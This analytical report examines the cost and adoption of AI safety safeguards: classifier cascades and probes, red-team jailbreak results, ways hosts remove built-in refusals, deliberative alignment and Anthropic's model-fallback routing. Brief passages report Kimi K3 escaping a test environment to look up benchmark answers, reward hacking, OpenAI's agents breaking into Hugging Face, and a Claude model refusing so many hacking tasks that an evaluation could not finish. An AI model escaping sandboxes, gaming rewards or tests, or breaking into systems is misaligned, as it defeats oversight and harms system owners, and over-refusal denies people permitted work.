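If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 1%, 5% and 95%. Training then concentrates on the positions that the probe scores as most likely to be harmful. The probe learns to recognize these positions in harmful conversations, and it is penalized heavily for giving similarly high scores in harmless ones.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Haiku 4.5. The decision on those exchanges depends on both scores:

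final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On recorded attacks, the pair did better than two classifiers used together, which cost more to run.

If the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives 0 + 0.055 × 1, or 0.055, about an eighth of the 0.43 for the previous cascade. This matches the reported eightfold reduction. The table shows all four systems, with the old pair of classifiers' compute set at 100. It counts a weakness as serious if an attack got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

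| System | Relative computing cost | Production queries refused | Serious weaknesses found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 test queries |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

### How large were the improvements?

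Cunningham and colleagues emphasize a fortyfold reduction in computing, but they measure it against the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the old pair, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for the public, estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. If a model cost a third as much to run, the same classifier would add about 3%.

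Anthropic's reported 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, compares two different measures. The first is an increase in refusals measured in a small sample of conversations, and the second is the share of all production queries that the system flagged. When Cunningham and colleagues measured their own version of the old system on production queries, it refused 0.073%, so on that basis the drop was only about a third. The final system also refused more queries than either of the two systems immediately before it. On a million queries, it would refuse about 500, compared with 360 for the cascade of two classifiers. A company choosing between them would have to weigh the 140 extra refusals against an eightfold saving in computing.

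It is also unclear when customers began to benefit from the cheapest design. Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the system guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their figures come from a December 2025 shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without affecting what users see. Another version of the *Constitutional Classifiers++* abstract presents the cascade without probes as the production system, so Anthropic may have moved to the new design in stages.

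### What the attacks on the new system showed

The cheaper systems appear no weaker than the old one. Testers found eight serious weaknesses in about 993,000 queries against the three newer designs, less than half the old system's rate. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak.

Testers found too few serious weaknesses to rank the newer designs. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the cascade before it, they would have found about 1.7 on average in 198,000 queries. They found one, which could easily be chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between tests. Expert testers outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The final system might have similar weaknesses that the paid volunteers did not find.

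A cheap first check could be an attractive target, because an attacker who gets past it never faces the expensive one. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study of probes by Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, warned about this. It found that using a probe as the first stage of a cascade could cut the cascade's cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy, but none of its test attacks targeted the probes. Most were altered versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions, and the rest came from people attacking other classifiers. The later tests were more demanding, since people attacked the complete system. Anthropic argues that a model's internal activations are harder to manipulate than its answers. The test results are compatible with that, but they don't isolate the probe's contribution.

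Outsiders cannot check the costs either. The earlier study used made-up costs for its probes because the real ones would have revealed confidential details of Anthropic's models.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind reached a similar design for a different danger, requests for help with cyberattacks. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings had informed the use of probes in publicly available versions of Gemini. They give cost as a main reason for using probes, since having a comparably capable model read every conversation could double serving costs.

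The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026) points out that the two companies published their work independently in the same month. But their ideas were connected, since Kramár and colleagues cite Anthropic's earlier study of probes and use one of its designs as a baseline. This fits the prediction that a cheap safety method spreads more easily once someone publishes it, although Google might have developed its probes without Anthropic's work.

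Long prompts were the hardest engineering problem. Gemini can take in about a million tokens, and a harmful request may take up only a few of them, so a probe that averages its score over the whole text loses the signal. The simplest such probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. The researchers' preferred probe scores windows of ten tokens and uses the highest result. It missed 3% of these attacks, even though they had trained it only on short prompts. Training a more conventional probe on long prompts also worked, but training cost 22 times as much.

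Unlike Anthropic's cascade, theirs sends only uncertain requests to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It allows requests with a low probe score and flags those with a very high one, without a second opinion. The researchers found that this combination could make fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. By the cascade formula, that corresponds to passing on about 2% of requests, assuming they are of average length. Passing on 8% also gave a lower error than the probe or Flash could achieve alone. However, the margins of error are wide, so the ranking is uncertain.

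The researchers combined different kinds of mistakes into a single error score, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack because almost all real requests are harmless. The preferred probe scored 2.64% and Flash 2.04%, but the two differ much more on the individual kinds of mistakes.

| Type of mistake | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Preferred probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
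| Flags an ordinary coding request | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Flags a harmless security question | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Misses a short, direct attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Misses an attack spread over several messages | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Misses an already known jailbreak | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Misses a new, machine-written jailbreak | 20.7% | 42.5% |

The probe is a good substitute for Flash on only some kinds of attack. A company that looked only at the combined score could save a great deal of money without noticing that it was missing twice as many new jailbreaks. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defense. They tested only the text going into the model, so the results don't show how well a probe would catch a harmful answer. The results also don't include the share of Gemini's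 traffic that the probes cover.

### Why OpenAI accepted a higher cost

OpenAI also uses two stages, but its second stage uses much more compute. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal reasoning model that checks content against a written safety policy. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner then reviews it. In some launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of total compute.

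If safety reasoning accounts for 16% of total compute, it adds about 19% to the compute used for everything else. That is closer to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's old system than to the overhead of its new one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI did not define "total compute" or name the launches. Safety Reasoner also checks images and videos while other models generate them.

OpenAI's first check may partly explain the cost of its screening. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it looks for a topic, while Anthropic's looks for attempts to get around the safeguards. A topic filter passes on a student's biology homework as well as a request for help with a weapon, so the second check has more traffic to process. If the first check were free and the second cost as much as the original answer, passing on 19% of traffic would be enough to produce OpenAI's figure. OpenAI has not published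 the share it actually passes on.

OpenAI says it uses Safety Reasoner mainly because the model can follow a new policy as soon as someone writes it. An ordinary classifier learns a policy indirectly, from thousands of labeled examples, so the company has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. When OpenAI launches a model, it often starts with strict rules and devotes a lot of computing to safety, then adjusts the rules as it learns how people use the product. In effect, OpenAI pays more for each request to avoid the delay and expense of building a new classifier.

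That could make commercial sense even without a strong concern for safety. A company loses money each week it delays a product, and a scandal at launch could cost more than the extra computing. A high cost is also easier to accept if it's temporary, though OpenAI did not say how far the 16% fell after those launches.

To save money, OpenAI uses the small classifiers to limit what Safety Reasoner has to read. It sometimes runs the review in the background so that users don't have to wait. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate than a model reasoning from a written policy. The announcement includes only comparisons on fixed sets of labeled content and no tests of Safety Reasoner against determined attackers, so it doesn't show that the extra computing makes the system more robust.

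### When the cheaper check is the better one

Reasoning can even make a classifier catch less harmful content when it is allowed few false alarms, the condition that matters most in a large product. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025), a study from Apple, compared classifiers that reason before answering with the same classifiers answering immediately. Reasoning usually improved overall accuracy. But when the researchers allowed only 1% of harmless content to be flagged, a safety classifier based on the open model Llama-3-8B caught 40.0% of the harmful content without reasoning and 13.8% with it.

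The explanation is that reasoning tended to make the classifier more confident when it was wrong. A company controls false positives by acting only on scores above a threshold. Without reasoning, many of the classifier's mistakes had middling scores, so a high threshold removed them. In one example, the classifier initially gave a harmless message a 9% chance of being unsafe, but raised this to 99% by the end of its reasoning. Mistakes like this score as high as real threats, so a threshold strict enough to exclude them also excludes many real threats.

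The same pattern appeared in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, which caught 30.6% of harmful content without reasoning and 16.8% with it. Telling the model to flag content only if it was, say, 90% certain improved its results with reasoning, but it generally still did better when it answered immediately. In Google's tests, the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro also had a slightly higher combined error than Flash.

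A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for a classifier that acts alone on all traffic, because it would block about 10,000 of every million harmless requests. Anthropic's final system refuses about 500 queries per million. A second-stage classifier can have a higher false-positive rate because it screens less traffic. If it receives only 5.5% of traffic and wrongly flags 1% of that, it blocks about 550 requests per million. The disadvantage of reasoning also shrinks as the permitted false-positive rate rises, so OpenAI's choice to reserve reasoning for the second stage may be sensible. But the harmless requests that reach a second stage have already looked suspicious, and Chegini and colleagues did not test that situation.

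Reasoning also helped with some tasks. When QwQ-32B checked whether answers about COVID-19 matched their sources, it caught 70.6% of the errors with reasoning and 26.6% without, again at a 1% false positive rate. Averaging the two scores raised the share of errors caught to 79.2%, and across the error-checking tests the average generally matched or beat the better of the two methods. Averaging requires running the classifier both ways, so it would cost a company slightly more than reasoning alone.

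## Do safety methods built into the model spread more widely than separate safeguards?

Anthropic and Google host their own models, so they can run a separate safety classifier on every request. Other developers, including several leading Chinese ones, publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with suitable computers can then host the model. Every copy starts with the results of safety training because they are part of the weights, and the host pays little or nothing extra per request for them. A separate classifier protects a copy only if the host installs it and pays to run it.

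Safety methods built into a model reach more copies of it than separate safeguards do. But the training that nearly all developers have adopted mainly makes models more useful, and how much of it addresses safety varies widely.

### What a downloaded model leaves behind

The safeguards around DeepSeek's R1 depend heavily on who hosts the model. On the company's own service, software first compares each user message with a list of keywords for risky subjects, a step that costs almost nothing to run. If it finds a match, another model, DeepSeek-V3, checks the exchange against written safety standards, and the system then decides whether to withdraw the answer. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), compares R1 with and without this system on 1,120 risky questions and on jailbreak versions of such questions.

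| Setup | Unsafe answers, direct questions | Refusals, direct questions | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Refusals, jailbreaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with the screening system | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |

People who download R1 get only the protection in the first row. DeepSeek advises them to add a similar system but cannot make them.

Hosts can choose from several free classifiers. Alibaba, IBM and OpenAI have all published one, and the French company Mistral released another, Shieldstral, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The obstacle to using one is more likely to be the memory and computing power it needs, especially on a phone. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026), a study from the chip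 company Qualcomm, tested models with one to three billion parameters and found that adding a separate guard model roughly doubled the resources needed.

Researchers replaced a separate guard model with a soft prompt, about 100 learned vectors placed in front of each request. The vectors are trained so that the main model gives its normal answer when the guard would have allowed it and a fixed refusal otherwise. The soft prompt increased computation by less than 10% and memory use by less than 1%. Replacing the guard would save much less, relative to total cost, for a large commercial model, because a small guard adds relatively little to the cost of running it.

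Alfarra and colleagues also show how far the substitute can differ from the original. Let *D* be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two systems give to any set of responses. For any test that scores responses between −1 and 1:

difference in average score ≤ 2 × *D*

If *D* is 0.02, the average scores differ by at most 0.04. This guarantee applies only to the kind of requests used to measure *D*, and attackers look for unusual ones.

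A host can also remove built-in protection with further training, and compressing a model to save money can weaken that protection. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation of a Chinese model, warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well these resist jailbreaks. But removing trained-in refusals takes deliberate work, unlike simply not installing a classifier.

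### Training from human feedback

The most widely used built-in method is training from human feedback, and OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known early example. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write sample answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Reinforcement learning then made the model more likely to give answers that the reward model scored highly.

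In 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The computing needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the smaller model would need less than 1% as much. For the 175-billion-parameter version, the final stage of training used only 1.6% as much computing as GPT-3's original training.

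Safety improved less. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. On tasks such as summarizing, it made up information roughly half as often as GPT-3. But it usually followed harmful instructions, and when the prompt asked for as much bias as possible, it produced more toxic output than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

Companies have since changed who gives the feedback. To train R1, DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had judged for helpfulness, and 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe. Each general prompt belonged to only one of these sets, so a developer could leave out the safety set. The wide use of feedback training is therefore weak evidence of how much safety training developers do.

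### Context distillation

Context distillation removes the cost of a long safety prompt by training the model to behave as if the prompt were there. *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the quantity that training minimizes. If *t* is the prompt, *x* a user's request and *y* a response, then:

loss = average over *x* of KL(*p*(*y* | *t*, *x*), *q*(*y* | *x*))

Here *p* is the original model with the prompt, and *q* is the new model without it. The loss is zero when both give every response the same probability. According to *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022), the two start as the same model and differ only in their input.

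Caching would cut the cost of the 4,600-word prompt described earlier from about three cents per request to 0.3 cents, so most of the saving is now available without training. A company can also edit a prompt in minutes, while changing a distilled rule requires retraining the model. This may be why there is little public evidence of plain context distillation in current products.

Researchers are still studying how to distill safety prompts into models. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) distills a prompt for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards, so the method could also make a classifier cheaper to run. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a varied set of one-paragraph safety prompts instead of a single long prompt.

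The same technique can remove reasoning as well as instructions. In one version in *Learning by Distilling Context*, the original model works through a problem step by step, but the new model learns to predict only the final answer. This would save far more than removing a cached prompt, but a monitor would have no reasoning steps to read.

### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's o-series models use a related method that keeps the reasoning, described in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful and puts the relevant safety policy in the prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that is given the policy filters out poor examples. OpenAI then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns both the rules and how to apply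 them. The company then uses reinforcement learning, with the same reward model scoring the answers. People do not have to write or label any of the sample answers.

With deliberative alignment, the policy no longer takes up input tokens, but the model may use output tokens to recall it. At Claude Opus 5's prices, 300 tokens of reasoning about a policy would cost 0.75 cents, more than twice as much as reading the 4,600-word prompt from the cache. But a reasoning model with the policy in its prompt would probably reason about it too, so deliberative alignment may still be cheaper.

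OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the added tokens, but *ReasAlign* (2026) measured them for a similar defense. This defense trains models to reason about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. It used more tokens than a defense without reasoning in most cases. The increase was large on one security test and minimal on two other tests. It used fewer tokens on a test of ordinary helpfulness.

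Reasoning about the rules may add less safety than it appears to. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied four open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. A probe of a model's internal state at the first reasoning token could predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88% (guessing would give 50%). Turning reasoning on left the usual outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts, and no model became better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

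OpenAI reported that o1 was better at both than other leading models, including its own GPT-4o. This is compatible with the result from Ri and colleagues, because OpenAI compared different models while they compared each model with itself. Much of o1's advantage may come from its training rather than the reasoning it writes for each request. If so, a company could shorten that reasoning and keep most of the safety. The ThinkSafe experiments suggest that the company should still include safety reasoning in the training examples.

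### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing documents about it, such as detailed material on biological weapons, from the training data. This adds nothing to the cost of each request, and a host cannot switch it off. Someone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to train it further.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested how hard it is to restore dangerous knowledge that was filtered out of a model's training data. The filtered models resisted attempts to do so for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens. Further training on harmless data did not restore the knowledge either, although such training weakened another safeguard in the same study. A well-funded attacker could train for longer, but most people who download a model would not.

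The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company filtered hacking material out of the model's training text and reinforcement learning exercises while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the safety measures, so it failed twice as often.

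The filtered model is still good at hacking. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, scored 33.3% on the same test, and DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%. Without filtering, Moonshot's model would have overtaken DeepSeek's on this test. This fits the company's stated aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

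Filtering may have had a limited effect because Moonshot built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so the new model could have kept some of K3's hacking knowledge. General programming skill also helps with hacking. The filtered model scored 65.7% on a coding test, close to Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%, so filtering did not prevent it from competing on ordinary work. A company considering the same approach would also want to know how the unfiltered version scored.

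### Why DeepSeek set step-by-step rewards aside

A built-in method can fail to spread even if it improves both safety and performance. In process supervision, a reward model scores each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. This should make the reasoning easier for people to follow and approve. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported a "negative alignment tax, at least in the math domain" and predicted that this could increase the method's adoption.

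OpenAI tested the method by generating many solutions to each math problem and having a reward model choose the best. The reward model trained on individual steps chose correct solutions more often than one trained on final answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), which described the experiment, found that training on steps gave better results at every amount of training data tested.

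The negative tax was a gain in accuracy, not a lower cost per request. Choosing the best of ten solutions requires generating all ten, which makes each request more expensive. A company could avoid that cost by using the rewards only during training, but the experiment did not show that this would work as well. A LessWrong post about the announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, also argues that the results concern capability and relate to safety only by analogy.

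DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards early in the development of R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model trained on a learned reward may also find ways to score well without reasoning well, which is known as reward hacking. DeepSeek would have had to keep retraining the reward model, which takes a lot of computing and complicates the rest of training.

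It also had a cheaper alternative for mathematics and code, where simple rules can check whether the final answer is right. Trained with these rules and an equally weighted reward for correct formatting, R1's precursor improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition.

None of DeepSeek's reasons involves the cost of answering requests. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that human labels for each step are reliable but expensive. A developer has to pay for them before it knows whether the method will work. When a simpler method also produces a strong model, a small gain in accuracy may not justify the expense.

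DeepSeek did use learned rewards where no rule could check the answer, including for safety. But it limited them to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Other developers may have reached different conclusions about step-by-step rewards. OpenAI describes deliberative alignment as partly process-based, and *VeriGate* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to make step-by-step rewards harder to exploit.

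### What companies report using

The table compares built-in methods with separate safeguards. It draws on descriptions by companies and outside assessments from 2025 and 2026, and on OpenAI's slightly earlier account of deliberative alignment.

| Developer | Built into the model | Separate safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (closed) | Training from human and AI feedback | Probes and classifiers |
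| OpenAI (closed) | Deliberative alignment | Small classifiers, then Safety Reasoner |
| Google (closed) | Training from human and AI feedback | Probes for cyberattack requests |
| DeepSeek, R1 (open) | Rewards for helpfulness and safety | Keyword list, then review by DeepSeek-V3, on its own service |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Hacking material removed from training data | Not described |
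| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 (open) | Not described, but tests suggest some refusals | Not described |

A company may use a safety method without reporting it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, yet NIST found that the model might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, which suggests some safety training. However, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than US models and helped develop cyberattacks. In another assessment by the nonprofit SaferAI, it refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish the test.

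UK and US government agencies found a similar weakness in Kimi K3, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The agencies turned off the system-level safeguards on US closed models to compare the models' abilities, but the public versions have them on.

There are few broader comparisons. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) found all three open models less safe than Claude Opus 4.8 and noted that dedicated independent studies of open models "barely exist". Ubicloud, a cloud company, commissioned the study from a security firm.

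The available reports suggest feedback training is close to universal, while separate safeguards are most common where the developer runs the service. Neither pattern shows that serving cost is the cause.

### Better products, law and customer demand

Product quality explains the spread of feedback training better than lower serving costs do. OpenAI used it on its largest model as well as smaller ones, although this saved nothing per request on the largest. A company trying mainly to save money would have used the training to replace large models with small ones. People preferred the largest model's output to the original GPT-3's about 85% of the time. OpenAI also warned in the 2022 paper that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption", where "tax" meant lost performance.

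Legal requirements may explain some of the separate screening. DeepSeek's safety standards require answers to comply with local laws and policies, and cover matters such as social division as well as crime. According to The Next Web, Stanford researcher Graham Webster has noted that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. That focus could help explain why a Chinese company would screen its own service carefully but release weights that readily help with hacking. In the United States, the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber risk reviews of certain closed models but reportedly does not cover open ones.

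Customer demand can work against safeguards. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A model that refuses all hacking requests would be of little use for that task. *When guardrails go wrong* quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who argues that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models perform makes the United States less competitive. Feedback training avoids this conflict because a developer can use it without training the model to refuse requests.

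Moonshot's filtering is harder to explain commercially, since it saved nothing per request and removed an ability that some customers want. The company was under scrutiny at the time. The White House had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August Kimi K3 reportedly escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers. China also proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the launch, which was probably too late to prompt the filtering, though Moonshot may have expected the rules. The company's stated concern about releasing dangerous weights may also have been genuine, because a company that publishes weights cannot recall them or add a classifier to every copy later.

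## What happens when risky requests are sent to a different model?

A company that hosts several models can send risky requests to a different model, as Anthropic and OpenAI have both done. Since June 2026, Anthropic has sent flagged requests from its Claude Fable models to cheaper models, and it has extended this arrangement to more of its products. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive ChatGPT conversations to slower, more expensive reasoning models, but a month later it began moving them to a fast model instead. Both outcomes are what we would expect if cost determined which safeguards last, but the details of the two cases make this explanation less certain.

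### How the Fable 5 fallback works

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to everyone on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, the model was capable enough in cybersecurity and biology to help someone cause serious damage. Classifiers therefore check every request to Fable 5. At launch, they looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers to copy its abilities. Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model, answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice.

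Anthropic set the classifiers to flag requests broadly, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It said that it wanted to release the model safely and quickly, and that an answer from Opus was "a far better experience" than a refusal. Approved security organizations could use Mythos 5 at the same price without the cybersecurity safeguards, which suggests that Anthropic was worried about who was asking rather than how much the answers cost.

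Protection depends on the weaker model, Opus 4.8, as well as the classifiers, because Opus 4.8 may still answer a dangerous request sent to it. It has its own safeguards, but they are less strict. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. However, the testers blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to Opus 4.8, and did not try to evade the safeguards, so the result doesn't show how much an attacker could achieve with both models. In a separate program, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking the classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test.

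The fallback to a different model is on by default in the Claude apps, though users can turn it off. Developers who build on Claude receive a refusal unless they request the fallback. All Fable traffic is screened, so the fallback covers only part of the screened traffic.

### What a flagged request costs the customer

Fable 5 launched at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, double the price of Opus 4.8, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). This report's example request, with 2,000 input tokens and 4,500 output tokens, would cost 24.5 cents on Fable 5 and 12.25 cents on Opus 4.8.

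Long conversations are more complicated because each model has its own cache. Suppose a developer has a 100,000-token conversation stored for Fable 5 and asks a short question that the cybersecurity classifier flags. The conversation has to go to Opus 4.8, which has never processed it. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain how Anthropic billed for this in June:

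1. The classifier blocks the request before Fable 5 writes anything, so the customer pays nothing for Fable 5's input.
2. Opus 4.8 processes the whole conversation. Anthropic would normally charge 125% of the base input price to store it for five minutes, or 200% for an hour. Instead it charges 10%, as if Opus 4.8 had stored the text already.
3. Opus 4.8 writes the reply, and the customer pays its normal output price.

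Anthropic applies the discount automatically if it handles the retry. Developers who write their own retry have to send back a code that comes with the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*, the code expires after five minutes and works only if the new request matches the refused one.

The table shows how this changes the bill, assuming a 4,500-token reply in both cases and ignoring the few tokens in the new question.

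| Who answers, and how Anthropic bills it | Short request, nothing stored | 100,000-token stored conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 answers | $0.245 | $0.325 |
| Opus 4.8 answers, with the discount | $0.1225 | $0.1625 |
| Opus 4.8 answers, without the discount (five-minute storage) | Not applicable | $0.7375 |

With the discount, the customer pays half as much for the weaker model's answer. Without it, a flagged question in a long conversation would cost more than twice as much as an answer from Fable 5, even though a weaker model answered it.

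The customer can still lose money if the classifier intervenes partway through a reply, because Anthropic charges for Fable 5's input and everything it has written. If Fable 5 had written 2,000 tokens in the long conversation, that would add 20 cents. With a full-length reply from Opus 4.8, the total would be about 36 cents, or 12% more than if Fable 5 had finished the reply.

### What a flagged request costs Anthropic

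The discount does not reduce Anthropic's own computing costs, because Opus 4.8 still has to process the 100,000 tokens. Fable 5 may also have read the request before the classifier blocked it. At list prices, which are a rough guide to the work involved, it would cost $0.10 for Fable 5 to read the stored conversation, $0.625 for Opus 4.8 to process and store it, and $0.1125 for the reply. The total, about $0.84, is more than two and a half times the price of letting Fable 5 answer.

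The saving comes later in the conversation. Once Opus 4.8 has stored the text, each further reply costs about 16 cents less than one from Fable 5, so Anthropic would recover the extra expense after about four more replies. In the Claude apps, the conversation stays with Opus unless the user switches back. For developers who have requested the fallback, Anthropic's system sends later messages straight to Opus, the weaker model, for about an hour after the switch. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that this avoids paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably block again.

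Rerouting a short request saves Anthropic money from the start. At the same prices, having Fable 5 read the example request and Opus 4.8 answer it would cost 14.25 cents, 42% less than having Fable 5 answer it. But even if flagged sessions made up the full 5% and each cost half as much as usual, the total saving would be only 2.5%, and part of that would go toward running the classifiers.

Refusing risky requests outright would save Anthropic more money than sending them to a different model, where it pays for an extra answer to keep its customers satisfied. Rerouting therefore looks like a cost saving only in comparison with letting Fable 5 answer everything.

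The effect on profit also depends on how the customer pays. Developers pay by the token, so Anthropic both earns and spends less when a cheaper model answers. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee whichever model answers, so Anthropic keeps the savings. Anthropic was short of computing capacity at launch, and planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks before charging for it separately. Fallbacks would have eased the shortage slightly, but removing the model from subscriptions would have eased it much more.

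The greater financial benefit of fallback was probably an earlier release, which isn't reflected in the cost of individual requests. Anthropic says that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months. During that time, the company would have earned nothing from the more than 95% of sessions that involved no fallback.

### Why Anthropic narrowed the fallback

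On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced an improved classifier that sends fewer biology-related requests to the cheaper model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that the classifier reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic would have had little reason to make this change if it had mainly wanted to save computing power.

At launch, the system blocked almost all biology questions, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution with advice from experts and retrained it. Fable 5 could then answer most everyday health and educational questions, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design were still sent to a different model. Anthropic said it made the change because of false positives and did not mention computing costs.

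How much this reduced the saving depends on how many fallbacks involved biology, which Anthropic did not report. If half did, and 5% of sessions had fallen back before, about 2.9% would have fallen back afterward. The maximum saving would then have dropped from 2.5% to about 1.4% of total cost.

Anthropic said it had checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for professional research that someone could misuse. The announcement does not give the share of such requests that the old and new classifiers caught, so outsiders cannot tell whether some of the improvement for users came from weakening the safeguard.

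By then, Anthropic had also replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the model that answered flagged biology questions. deeplearning.ai's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Opus 5 as cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks. Users therefore lost less when their requests were rerouted, but anyone with a harmful purpose also got help from a stronger model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* argues that Opus 5 is still less capable than Fable 5 at the long research projects that pose a significant biological risk.

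### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

The fallback remains in both later versions of Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how it worked after the release of Fable 5.2. Requests involving offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8, and biology requests go to Opus 5. If someone tries to extract the model's hidden reasoning, which could help them copy the model, the system now blocks the request instead of sending it to another model.

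The classifiers also cover a small set of tasks in building advanced language models, such as designing chips for them. Opus 5 answers these requests. Anthropic's guide for developers says that such requests could help people develop competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. The same mechanism can therefore protect the public or the company's business, and outsiders could not tell which purpose it served from the number of fallbacks alone.

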